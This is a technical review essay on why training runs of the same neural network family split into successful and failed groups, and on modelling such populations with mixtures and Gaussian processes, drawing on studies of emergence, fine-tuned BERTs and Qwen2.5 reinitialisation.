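### A gradual change that looks like a jump

Suppose successful runs score about 90% on some task and failed runs about 5%, with little variation within each group. If the share of successes is $\pi$, the mean score is $5 + 85\pi$ percent. When the share rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the mean rises from 30.5% to 64.5%. The most common score stays at about 5% until successes outnumber failures, then jumps to about 90%.

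No network in this family scores near the mean of 30.5%. The standard deviation is $85\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$, which is 39 percentage points when the share $\pi$ is 0.3. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would put half the networks between 20% and 80%, where there are none, and more than a fifth below zero.

Now suppose a researcher trains one network at each of five sizes, and the chances of success, from smallest to largest, are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With probability 0.57, the smaller networks fail and the larger ones succeed. This looks like an ability that appears at a particular size, but that size would often change if the researcher repeated the experiment with new seeds. With probability 0.41, a smaller network succeeds where a larger one fails, so the curve drops at some point.

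Researchers call a language model's ability *emergent* if it appears abruptly as models get larger. Most studies of emergence train one network per size, so they cannot show whether networks suddenly become able to learn the ability or gradually become more likely to learn it.

### Early evidence from fine-tuned BERTs

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERTs, which scored almost identically on ordinary test examples. On average, any two gave the same answer to 93.1% of those examples. On pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped, the mean accuracy was 19% and the standard deviation was 17 percentage points. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would put 13% of the runs below zero. Accuracy cannot be negative, so the distribution is not normal. The runs do not necessarily fall into two groups, though, because a skewed distribution with a single peak could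 have the same mean and standard deviation.

Juneja and colleagues later found better evidence of groups in the same networks. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that some of the BERTs used syntactic features and generalised relatively well, while the rest treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words and failed badly. Juneja and colleagues found essentially the same division in the weights. The two groups were in separate *basins* of the loss landscape, which are regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. Because the division appears in both the weights and the behaviour, it is unlikely to be just a result of where someone set a cutoff in the scores.

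McCoy and colleagues also cite Liška and colleagues, who had earlier trained 5,000 recurrent networks to combine simple lookup tables. Most failed to generalise to new combinations, but a few generalised well. A researcher who had trained only ten networks might not have seen any of the successful ones.

### Addition and counting

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, linked such groups to the debate about emergence. The work first appeared in 2025, and they revised it in February 2026. It covers four tasks:

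| Task | Networks | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Small transformers trained from scratch | 200 |
| Counting | Small transformers trained from scratch | 250 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Partly reinitialised Qwen2.5 models | 80 |
| Forming English questions | Small transformers trained from scratch | 80 |

For addition, the networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. They wrote the answer backwards, with hints marking each digit's position, and an answer counted only if every digit was right. Zhao and colleagues varied the networks' width from one to 12 attention heads per layer and, separately, their depth from one to 12 layers.

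The smallest networks all failed. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a low-accuracy group and a high-accuracy group, and as size increased, most runs came to fall in the high-accuracy group. The most common accuracy jumped at one size, while the mean rose more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues counted runs that scored above 20% as successes. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy both increased gradually, apart from a sharp change between two and three layers.

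The successful group appeared suddenly. Some runs already generalised well when the networks reached three layers, or two heads per layer, and there was no intermediate size at which a single group gradually stretched and divided. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires, which may be well below the size at which most runs succeed. But 200 failures out of 200 are also compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5%, so the experiment can't fully distinguish a size at which success is impossible from one at which it is very rare.

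In the counting task, a network received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to list every number from the first to the second. Training used sequences of up to 30 numbers and the test used sequences of 60. For networks with four layers, mean accuracy fell and then rose as width increased. Mean accuracy among successful runs, defined here as those above 50%, rose throughout, but the share of runs that succeeded fell and then recovered. The mean across all runs could therefore make wider networks seem worse at counting even where their successful runs had improved.

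Zhao and colleagues also drew scaling curves the usual way, using the same seed number for every network size. On counting, the curve for seed 93 showed a sudden breakthrough, while the curve for seed 205 rose almost steadily. The same seed number produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes, so the shape of a curve is not a property of its seed. Each curve is a series of independent draws, as in the example with five sizes.

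### Whether the scoring creates the groups

One objection to these results is that a strict score can turn a small difference between networks into a large one. If a network gets each digit right with probability 0.90, independently, it gets all 40 right 1.5% of the time. At 0.99 per digit, it gets all 40 right 67% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument about emergence in general, and called many apparent breakthroughs a mirage that better metrics would remove.

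To check, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a score based on the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct token. They took the worst token in each answer and averaged over the test set $X$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \max_i L_i(x)$$

This score has no threshold, but the addition runs still formed two groups. On counting, the failed runs' scores were more spread out, with a wide, low peak. The score does emphasise the worst token. Zhao and colleagues chose this emphasis because errors are rare and averaging over all tokens would hide them.

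They also used *Hartigan's dip test*, which measures the distance between the observed distribution and the closest distribution with one peak. If $F_n(y)$ is the share of runs that score $y$ or less, the dip is

$$D = \min_{G} \max_y |F_n(y) - G(y)|$$

where $G$ ranges over the cumulative distributions with a single peak. When two groups are very narrow and far apart, the dip is half the share of the smaller one, so it can't exceed 0.25. A group with 5% of the runs gives a dip of only 0.025, which is easy to miss in a sample of 80. A small p-value is evidence against a single peak but does not reveal how many groups there are or how large they are.

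For the Qwen2.5 models with 10% multiple-choice data, the test rejected a single peak in the loss (p < 0.001) and was also significant for the loss on forming questions. These results are stronger evidence than two peaks in accuracy would be. Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so runs can pile up at those limits even when their log-odds have a single peak. The loss has no upper limit where failed runs could pile up.

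### Two rules for forming questions

The question-formation task is the most relevant to inductive bias, because both groups of runs have learned something systematic. The network has to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the question should begin "Does my unicorn move". A linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, gives the same answer as the tree-based rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules disagree on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the tree-based rule moves "does" and the linear rule moves "doesn't".

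The questions in the training data fit both rules, and the out-of-distribution test uses only sentences for which the two rules give different results. A network that always follows the tree-based rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained 50 seeds on each of several datasets for this task. The datasets also contained statements for the network to copy unchanged. Some of these were *centre-embedded*, meaning that a clause such as "who doesn't sing" interrupts the main clause. All 50 seeds failed to learn the tree-based rule when none of the statements were centre-embedded, but the networks strongly favoured it when all of them were. The copied statements therefore changed the mixing weights, even though they contained no examples of how to form a question.

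Many runs in between did not settle on either rule. Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and measured its instability by the average change in accuracy from one test to the next:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} |\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}|$$

Across five mixtures of centre-embedded and simpler statements, stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%, while unstable runs often finished in between. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is clearly bimodal only when they exclude the unstable runs. Excluding these runs helps to identify the two rules, but a description of the whole family should include them, along with runs like the failed PolyPythias. A third, broad component could represent the unstable runs.

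The variety of the copied statements also affected what the networks learned and how stable training was. With fewer than five distinct sentence structures, training was stable, but the networks memorised, applying the tree-based rule only to structures they had seen. With five to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more the networks reliably learned the tree-based rule.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the task with 80 seeds per setting and 600,000 training steps, twice as many steps as Qin and colleagues used. When 10% of the copied statements favoured the tree-based rule, mean accuracy rose from near 0% to about 80%. Individual runs scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. Even when all the copied statements favoured the tree-based rule, some runs still learned the linear one. The longer training may have given more runs time to settle, but neither paper tests this directly.

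Network size changed the shape of the distribution. When 90% of the copied statements favoured the tree-based rule, three-layer networks formed one group that followed it around 70% of the time, so most of them applied the rules inconsistently. Six-layer networks formed two groups, a large one at 100% and a smaller one at 0%. If 70% of the six-layer runs had followed the tree-based rule, both sizes would have had the same mean, but a user would have faced different risks. A typical three-layer network gets some questions wrong, while a six-layer network gets either nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

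The share of six-layer networks that learn the tree-based rule directly measures the family's inductive bias, given the copied statements. Explaining why networks learn this rule rather than another takes a different kind of model.

### Partly reinitialised language models

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times is too expensive for most researchers. Zhao and colleagues instead took pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training the whole model. The training data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

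With 5% MMLU data, most of the smaller models scored near 0% because they did not produce answers in the required format. With 10%, they split into one group near 0% and another at or above 25%, the score from guessing among four options. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. The two groups at 10% therefore differ mainly in whether a model answers in the right format, so the split is not evidence that only some runs kept their general knowledge.

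The larger model scored around 25% or better in every run with 10% MMLU data, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its size. But it trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The main text gives 80 runs per mixture for both sizes, while an appendix gives 20 per mixture for the larger model.

Whether these runs can stand in for independently pretrained networks depends on what the population is supposed to represent. All the smaller models began with nearly the same weights, and those weights came from a network that could already answer multiple-choice questions. The experiment measures how often copies of one network relearn an ability after losing their last layers. Suppose that for pretrained network $c$ the share of successful copies is $\pi_c$, and that

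$$\log\frac{\pi_c}{1-\pi_c} = \mu + u_c, \qquad u_c \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_c^2)$$

Eighty copies of one network give a good estimate of $\pi_c$ for that network but no information about $\sigma_c^2$. Another pretraining run might produce a network whose copies nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that their BERTs would have varied even more if each had been pretrained separately.

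Evidence suggests that independent pretraining leads to lasting differences. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far next-token predictions diverge between models trained with different seeds. The predictions first became more alike, then sharply less alike. Those of larger models became more alike again later in training, but those of smaller models never did. Predictions agreed less reliably on rare words and on content words such as nouns than on common words and function words.

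Fully independent runs can also divide into successes and failures. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten separately pretrained Pythia models at each of five sizes. One task was to complete the second copy of a repeated string. All ten models learned to do this at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million weights, but some of the smaller models never did, depending on the seed. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. These results support the central claim of Zhao and colleagues using runs with no reinitialisation.

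This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 0.74. Baherwani and colleagues also scored each task on a single prompt. When they tried several prompts for copying, only seven of the ten largest models succeeded on all of them. A network can only pass or fail a single prompt, so this score would produce two groups regardless of the underlying distribution. They partly address this by tracking the probability of the correct token during training, and that probability jumped in the runs they examined.

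Across 80 seeds, the training loss of Zhao and colleagues' language models had a smooth, nearly symmetric distribution with one peak, while the loss on MMLU was clustered. They conclude that the clusters are not merely a side effect of some runs training badly overall. That is reasonable for these runs, but the models shared most of their initial weights, so their training losses could be expected to be similar.

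Runs can also separate by pretraining loss. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports on eight language models pretrained from scratch that differed only in initial weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Eight runs are too few to estimate the shape of the distribution.

A nested design would help settle the matter. A researcher could take the ten largest PolyPythias, reinitialise the last layers of each 20 times, and continue training all 200 copies on the same mixture of data. If the success rate was similar for all ten starting networks, partial reinitialisation would be a fairly safe substitute for pretraining from scratch when studying this ability, and would use less compute. If some starting networks nearly always succeeded and others nearly always failed, the results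 from 80 copies of one network would mostly reflect chance differences in how that network was pretrained.

### Groups of training paths

Runs can separate in how they train as well as in what they learn. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained 40 networks on each of several tasks and calculated 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their mean and variance. They then fitted a single *hidden Markov model* to the runs on each task. In such a model, a run is always in one of a few unobserved states. The next state $h_t$ depends only on the current one, and each state has its own normal distribution for the statistics $m_t$:

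$$h_t \sim p(h_t \mid h_{t-1}), \qquad m_t \mid h_t = k \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

This is a mixture model in which a network can move between components (states) during training. Hu and colleagues chose the number of states using a criterion that penalises extra parameters, computed on held-out runs.

On modulo-113 addition, the runs took several paths through the states, and some converged thousands of passes through the data earlier than others. Hu and colleagues call a state a *detour* if some runs skip it and time spent there is correlated with slower convergence. On a standard image-classification task, all 40 runs took the same path.

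The difference came from the training settings rather than the tasks themselves, so whether a family has separate groups can depend on choices that have nothing to do with the data. When Hu and colleagues removed two features that stabilise the image classifier (batch normalisation and residual connections), its training runs split between two paths. Twenty-nine runs took a fast path, converging in 3,530 steps on average, 12 took a slow path that averaged 7,260, and one took both. Adding layer normalisation and using smaller batches eliminated the split in modular addition and made training about 30 times faster.

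These groups are less informative about inductive bias than the two rules for forming questions, because runs on different paths mostly differ in how quickly they learn, and two networks may reach the same generalisation by different paths.

Van der Wal and colleagues applied the method to the 50 PolyPythias, using five states. All but two runs passed through the states in the same sequence. Those two, the failed runs among the largest models, returned to earlier states and left the usual path long before their scores fell. The time that each of the ten largest models spent in each state predicted its final accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The small sample inflates this figure, since with ten runs and four free predictors the expected $R^2$ is 0.44 even if the predictors are irrelevant. Reliable prediction required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so using the method to stop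 bad runs early would save little computation.

### What fitting a full mixture would add

Zhao and colleagues describe their results as a mixture of successes and failures, but they do not fit a full hierarchical model. They count the addition runs above 20%, calculate the mean of those runs, and draw smoothed density estimates. A hierarchical mixture for the same data might be

$$z_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\pi(s_j)), \qquad \theta_j \mid z_j = k \sim \text{Beta}(a_k, b_k), \qquad y_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\theta_j)$$

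where $z_j$ is 1 if run $j$ belongs to the successful group, $\theta_j$ is its underlying accuracy and $\pi(s_j)$ is the share of successes at its size.

The model would replace the fixed cut-off with a probability. Suppose failed runs have a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 5 points, successful runs have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points, and both groups are roughly normal. A score of 18% is then almost equally likely in either group, so the probability that the run belongs to the successful group is close to the mixing weight. That probability is about 0.3 at a size where 30% of runs succeed, and about 0.7 at a size where 70% do. A cut-off of 20% counts the run as a failure in both cases.

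A fitted model would also give the uncertainty in the mixing weights. With 80 runs at one size, an observed share of 0.3 has a standard error of about five percentage points. If the share follows a smooth curve, the model can use runs at neighbouring sizes to make the estimate more precise, and can predict the share at sizes that nobody has trained. These predictions depend on the curve having the right shape. The simple logistic formula can only rise or only fall with size, so it would fit the counting task badly, where the share of successes first falls and then rises with width.

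The number of components also needs checking, because two normal components often fit a single skewed group better than one component does. A better fit therefore doesn't show that the networks learned two rules. A researcher can compare how well models with one, two and three components predict held-out runs, and can test whether the proposed groups differ in their behavior on new sentences or, as with the fine-tuned BERTs, in their weights.

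## Fitting one Gaussian process to a family of networks

The models so far describe each network by a single number, such as its accuracy or how often it follows a rule. When a network's output is a number, as in the three-point example, a researcher can instead model the whole curve that the network produces. A family of networks then corresponds to a distribution over functions, and a Gaussian process is a convenient way to describe such a distribution.

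Li and colleagues use Gaussian processes as *surrogate models* of neural networks. Engineers build a surrogate model when a system is too complex or expensive to study directly. They record the system's inputs and outputs, then fit a simpler model to them. Earth scientists have done the same to study flows of energy and heat over the planet's surface. A surrogate for a network family needs to describe what the family's functions have in common, but it doesn't need to copy any particular network.

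### A distribution over functions

Whichever inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ we choose, the values of a function drawn from a *Gaussian process* have a joint Gaussian distribution:

$$(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)) \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{m}, K), \qquad K_{ij} = k(x_i, x_j)$$

Researchers usually set the mean $\mathbf{m}$ to zero, so everything depends on the *kernel* $k$, which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A popular choice is the squared exponential kernel,

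$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the function's values and $\ell$ is the *lengthscale*. Values at inputs much closer together than $\ell$ are nearly equal, and values at inputs many lengthscales apart are almost independent. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, give a formula for how often such a function crosses zero on its way up, which works out at once every $2\pi\ell$ units on average. Halving the lengthscale therefore doubles the number of crossings.

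Now suppose we observe values $\mathbf{y}$ at some of the inputs, with noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. The function's value at a new input $x_*$ has a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean} = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{y}, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x_*, x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}_*$$

where $\mathbf{k}_*$ lists the covariances between the new input and the observed ones. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed values. The variance depends on where the observations are but not on what values they took.

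With a single noiseless observation $y$ and unit variance, the two formulas reduce to $\rho y$ and $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two inputs. If a network outputs 1.0 at one input and the correlation is 0.9, the prediction for the other input is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.44. If the correlation is 0.1, the prediction is 0.1, with a standard deviation of almost 1.

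### Scoring a kernel

To choose between kernels we can compare their marginal likelihoods, which here means averaging over all the functions that the Gaussian process allows. For a kernel with parameters $\theta$, its logarithm is

$$\log p(\mathbf{y} \mid X, \theta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{y}^\top (K_\theta + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|K_\theta + \sigma_n^2 I| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

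*GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (Rasmussen, 2022) interprets the first term of the formula as data fit and the second as a complexity penalty. The penalty is larger for kernels that spread their probability over many different functions. A short lengthscale allows many jagged curves, so each one gets little probability. A long lengthscale concentrates the probability on smooth curves, which makes the first term very low if the data vary rapidly. The last term depends only on the number of observations.

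Most complicated Bayesian models have no closed form for this probability, but Gaussian processes do. Grant gives this as one reason for choosing them, since a computer can maximise the closed form directly.

### From many networks to one kernel

Li and colleagues first described the method in their 2021 workshop paper as a form of meta-learning, because the kernel is learned across many separate learning problems. The full version of 2023 has these steps:

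1. Pick a network at random from the network family and a dataset at random from a family of related datasets.
2. Split the dataset into a training part and an evaluation part, and train the network on the training part.
3. Record the trained network's predictions at the evaluation inputs, ignoring the true answers there.
4. Repeat for many network-dataset pairs. The collected inputs and predictions are the behavioural dataset.
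5. Find the one set of kernel parameters that maximises the product of the marginal likelihoods,

$$\max_\theta \prod_{(r,s)} P_\theta\big(g_r(X_s) \mid X_s\big)$$

where $g_r(X_s)$ stands for the predictions of trained network $r$ at the evaluation inputs of dataset $s$. In practice one maximises the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, by moving the parameters a little at a time in the direction that increases it.

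This is a hierarchical model with a function at its middle level:

$$f_j \sim \mathcal{GP}(0, k_\theta), \qquad y_{ij} = f_j(x_i) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Each network-dataset pair $j$ has its own function $f_j$, drawn from the shared process. The population parameters are the kernel parameters $\theta$. Partial pooling also works here, since the posterior formulas combine a few outputs of a new network with the family's kernel to predict its other outputs. The term $\varepsilon_{ij}$ absorbs small departures from the kernel and keeps the matrix calculations stable. It is not measurement error, because a trained network normally gives the same output every time it receives the same input.

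The Gaussian process is fitted to the networks' predictions because fitting it to the true answers would estimate how the target functions vary, which is a property of the datasets. If the targets have sharp jumps and the networks smooth them over, only the predictions contain evidence of the smoothing. The networks predict on held-out inputs because a well-trained network mostly reproduces the answers it has seen when given its training inputs.

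### Three networks at two inputs

Suppose three networks make predictions at the same two inputs. To keep the arithmetic short, assume unit variance and no noise, so that the only unknown is the correlation $\rho$ between the inputs. For a network that predicts $a$ and $b$, the log marginal likelihood is

$$-\frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{2(1-\rho^2)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2) - \log 2\pi$$

| Network | Predictions | Log likelihood, $\rho = 0.9$ | Log likelihood, $\rho = 0.1$ |
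|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 0.9 | −1.51 | −2.66 |
| 2 | −0.8, −0.7 | −1.33 | −2.35 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.6 | −1.19 | −2.11 |
| Total | | −4.03 | −7.11 |

(The last column is off by 0.01 because of rounding.) The difference of 3.09 means the predictions are about 22 times as probable under the smoother prior.

Each network's two predictions are close to each other, which supports smoothness even though the networks disagree about whether the output is positive or negative. Averaging across the networks first would give 0.23 and 0.27 and discard nearly all the evidence about the kernel. Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) make the same criticism in *The Human Kernel* of earlier research on human function learning, which compared models with people's averaged answers.

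The best correlation for these predictions is about 0.995, which gives a total of −0.99. For a squared exponential kernel and inputs one unit apart, this corresponds to a lengthscale of 10, compared with 2.2 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.47 for a correlation of 0.1. At a correlation of 0.9999 the kernel is too smooth, and the total falls to −68.6 because every network's two predictions differ by 0.1, which such a kernel makes very unlikely.

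### When networks learn from the same data

The product of marginal likelihoods treats the function from each network-dataset pair as an independent draw from a zero-mean Gaussian process. This is reasonable for untrained networks with different seeds, but networks trained on the same dataset tend to learn similar functions. If fifty networks all learn the same sine wave, the calculation treats them as fifty independent functions that happen to coincide, and the fitted kernel mostly describes the wave. Using many datasets helps because the learned functions then differ, but the kernel still reflects the combined effect of the dataset family and the network family.

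Wilson and colleagues had already fitted kernels to people's predictions in a way that takes account of the training data. They maximise

$$\prod_{j} p\big(\mathbf{y}_*^{(j)} \mid \mathbf{y}, k_\theta\big)$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ are the training points that everyone saw and $\mathbf{y}_*^{(j)}$ are person $j$'s predictions. Each factor comes from the posterior formulas above. If the training points already explain why people agree, their agreement is no longer evidence about the kernel.

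They tested this on simulated learners. They generated 20 training points with one kernel and predictions with a different one, then tried to recover the kernel behind the predictions. From a single set of predictions, they could recover the kernel's fast variation but not its slow variation. With several sets, their estimate converged on the kernel used for the predictions, not the one used for the data. They also suggested using the approach on deep neural networks.

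Conditioning on the training data brings the estimate closer to an inductive bias in the strict sense, because it isolates the prior a learner would need to make the networks' predictions from that data. But it also assumes that learners update roughly as a Gaussian process would. Li and colleagues' objective avoids this assumption because it describes only the networks' behaviour after training. Fitting the same networks both ways would be worthwhile for anyone interested in inductive bias rather than behaviour in general.

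### Two kernels and what their parameters mean

The form of the kernel limits what the fit can discover. Li and colleagues use two forms. The *Matérn 5/2 kernel*, written here with a separate lengthscale $\ell_d$ for each input dimension, is

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2\left(1 + \sqrt{5}\,r + \tfrac{5}{3}r^2\right)e^{-\sqrt{5}\,r}, \qquad r^2 = \sum_d \frac{(x_d - x'_d)^2}{\ell_d^2}$$

The correlation is 0.83 at half a lengthscale, 0.52 at one and 0.14 at two. A long $\ell_d$ means that changing input $d$ barely affects the output, so the lengthscales indicate which inputs the networks' predictions depend on. The "5/2" is the value of a smoothness parameter $\nu$. Functions are twice differentiable at $\nu = 5/2$, once at $3/2$ and not at all at $1/2$, where they are jagged. As $\nu$ grows, the kernel approaches the squared exponential. Rasmussen and Williams note that above $7/2$ the exact value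 of $\nu$ is very hard to determine from noisy data.

The *spectral mixture kernel* can also represent repeating patterns. Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, derive it by describing the frequencies in a function with a mixture of $Q$ Gaussian distributions. For one-dimensional inputs at distance $\tau$,

$$k(\tau) = \sum_{q=1}^{Q} w_q \exp(-2\pi^2\tau^2 v_q)\cos(2\pi\tau\mu_q)$$

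The weight $w_q$ is the share of the variance due to component $q$, and $1/\mu_q$ is the component's period. If $\mu_q = 2$, for example, the component's values are positively correlated at inputs half a unit apart and negatively correlated at inputs a quarter of a unit apart. The variance $v_q$ controls how quickly the pattern loses its regularity. Wilson and Adams call $1/\sqrt{v_q}$ a lengthscale, although it is $2\pi$ times the lengthscale $\ell$ of the squared exponential kernel.

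A spectral mixture with enough components can approximate any *stationary* kernel, meaning one that depends only on the difference between two inputs. Wilson and Adams fitted ten components to 200 months of carbon dioxide readings from Hawaii. The fitted process used seven of them, captured the yearly cycle and predicted the next 301 months well, while the more common kernels did not extrapolate the pattern.

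Both formulas differ slightly from the ones Li and colleagues print, each of which seems to contain a misprint. Their Matérn kernel has an extra factor of 5 in the exponent, which would make the functions jagged, although their supplement describes them as twice differentiable. Their spectral mixture has an extra factor of $\pi$ inside the cosine.

### Fifty untrained networks at a time

As a first demonstration, Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian processes to untrained networks. The dataset family is empty in this case, so the fit describes a prior in the ordinary sense. They created four ensembles of 50 networks each, with 16 or 32 hidden layers of 128 units. Two ensembles used a sine function in each unit, and the other two used the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The random weights had a variance of 1.5, and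 the biases, the constants added in each unit, had a variance of 0.05.

For each ensemble they fitted a spectral mixture kernel with ten components and 30 parameters. The marginal likelihood of this kernel has many peaks, because a wrong frequency can fit better than all the frequencies near it. They therefore ran the optimisation from three random starting points and kept the best result. Then they drew random functions from each fitted process and plotted them beside the networks' functions.

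The draws for the sine networks were periodic, like the networks' own functions. The 32-layer sine networks varied faster than the 16-layer ones, and the kernel fitted to them had shorter lengthscales. Many of the ReLU networks' functions rose to a sharp corner, or *cusp*, and then fell, or fell to a cusp and then rose. The draws from the fitted process also rose and fell, but without the cusp.

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the form of the kernel, and the reason can be seen in its formula. Functions drawn from a spectral mixture are infinitely differentiable, so they have no corners. The kernel is also stationary, so it cannot make a turn more likely at one place than at another. In untrained ReLU networks, however, turns are more likely near zero. A first-layer unit with weight $w$ and bias $b$ switches on at $x = -b/w$. If the weights and biases are normally distributed with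 the variances above, half of these units switch on within 0.18 of zero.

This comparison is visual, with no numerical measure of fit. It shows that the method can tell quite different families apart and recover features that are easy to see in a plot. It is weaker evidence that the fitted kernel would be right about features that can't be seen by eye.

### Kernels for infinitely wide networks

For some untrained networks there is no need to estimate a kernel, because one can derive it. Rasmussen and Williams present a result by the statistician Radford Neal for a network with one hidden layer:

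$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\, h(x; u_j)$$

Here $h(x; u_j)$ is the output of hidden unit $j$ with input weights $u_j$. Let $b$ and the output weights $v_j$ be independent with mean zero, and let them have variances $\sigma_b^2$ and $\omega^2/N$. The sum then contains $N$ independent terms with identical distributions. As $N$ grows, the central limit theorem makes the outputs jointly Gaussian, with the kernel

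$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \omega^2\, \mathbb{E}_u[h(x; u)\,h(x'; u)]$$

For deeper networks, the covariances in one layer determine those in the next, so one can compute them layer by layer. *High-Dimensional Surrogate Modeling for Closed-Loop Learning of Neural-Network-Parameterized Model Predictive Control* (2025) sets out this calculation and uses the resulting kernel for a surrogate model. The kernel depends on the architecture and on settings such as the variance of the initial weights. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course on the theory of neural networks, explains this dependence and then covers networks of finite width.

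A derived kernel requires no training runs and has no sampling error, but it is exact only in the limit, and only for untrained networks or particular idealised kinds of training. Li and colleagues' learned kernels apply to finite networks with any optimiser, after any amount of training. However, they depend on which networks were sampled and which form of kernel the researcher chose. Li and colleagues use derived kernels in one check, on networks with layers of 1,024 units.

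Derived kernels also give a reason to doubt stationarity. For units that use the error function, a smooth step, the kernel has a closed form. If the input weights and biases have unit variance, the correlation between the outputs is 0.66 for inputs 0 and 1, but above 0.999 for inputs 10 and 11. Far from zero, nearly every unit has reached its limit, so the function is almost flat. A stationary kernel would give both pairs the same correlation, because the inputs in each pair are 1 apart.

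### Limits and possible remedies

Li and colleagues use type II maximum likelihood, so their fit gives no measure of uncertainty. In the example with three networks, the best lengthscale is 10, but every value from about 3.3 to 19 has at least a seventh of its likelihood. They suggest estimating the full posterior instead, using either Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible parameter values, or variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

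Stationarity is harder to fix because the fit doesn't show when the assumption fails. If the networks vary quickly in one region and slowly in another, a stationary kernel's fitted lengthscale will be too long for the first region and too short for the second. Li and colleagues suggest exploring a richer set of kernels. Rasmussen and Williams describe several that could help, including the network kernel derived above and one whose lengthscale varies with the input.

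Inverting an $n \times n$ matrix takes time proportional to $n^3$, so doubling the number of inputs multiplies the work by eight. Because the model treats the networks as independent draws, they can all share one matrix whose size depends only on the number of inputs. For fifty networks tested at 300 inputs, that matrix is 300 × 300. A single matrix covering all 15,000 predictions would take 125,000 times as much work to invert. Inversion is still slow when one dataset has many evaluation inputs, and Li and colleagues reduced their larger datasets to 2,000 points. They suggest using *inducing points*, a small set of inputs that stand in for the full set. Training the networks also takes a lot of computation, and they point to faster training methods to reduce it.

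Li and colleagues tested only regression tasks and feed-forward networks, in which information passes from input to output without loops. The method is in principle more general, but each extension requires a change. A classifier's labels are not Gaussian, so the marginal likelihood has no closed form, although one could model the log-odds instead. Inputs with many dimensions are a problem for the spectral mixture kernel, so they switched to the Matérn kernel for those. For a language model, the kernel would need a sensible measure of how similar two sentences are.

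Like normal random effects, a Gaussian process gives each prediction a distribution with only one peak, so it blends groups of networks that have learned different rules. Wilson and colleagues met this problem when they asked 40 people to continue a sawtooth curve. They sorted the answers into three clusters and drew new curves from the kernel learned for each cluster. A mixture of Gaussian processes would sort and fit in one model.

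### Related work since 2023

Few researchers seem to have extended the method, and no version for populations of transformers or classifiers has appeared yet. The closest recent work, *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), applies a similar idea to language models. The researchers drew functions from known Gaussian processes, put up to 49 input-output pairs from each function in a prompt, and had the language model predict the output for a new input. They then calculated how probable this prediction was under the posterior of a Gaussian process that had seen the same pairs, and repeated the calculation with different kernels. Like Wilson and colleagues, they therefore condition on what the learner has seen.

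For functions of one input, the predictions of all three sizes of Qwen-3 were most probable under the Matérn kernel with $\nu = 1/2$, the roughest tested, and least probable under the squared exponential. This ranking could arise even if the language models had no bias towards rough functions, because a rough kernel leaves more uncertainty about the next value and so penalises errors less. A prediction that misses the posterior mean by 0.5 has a log density of −11.1 if the standard deviation is 0.1 and −1.0 if it is 1.

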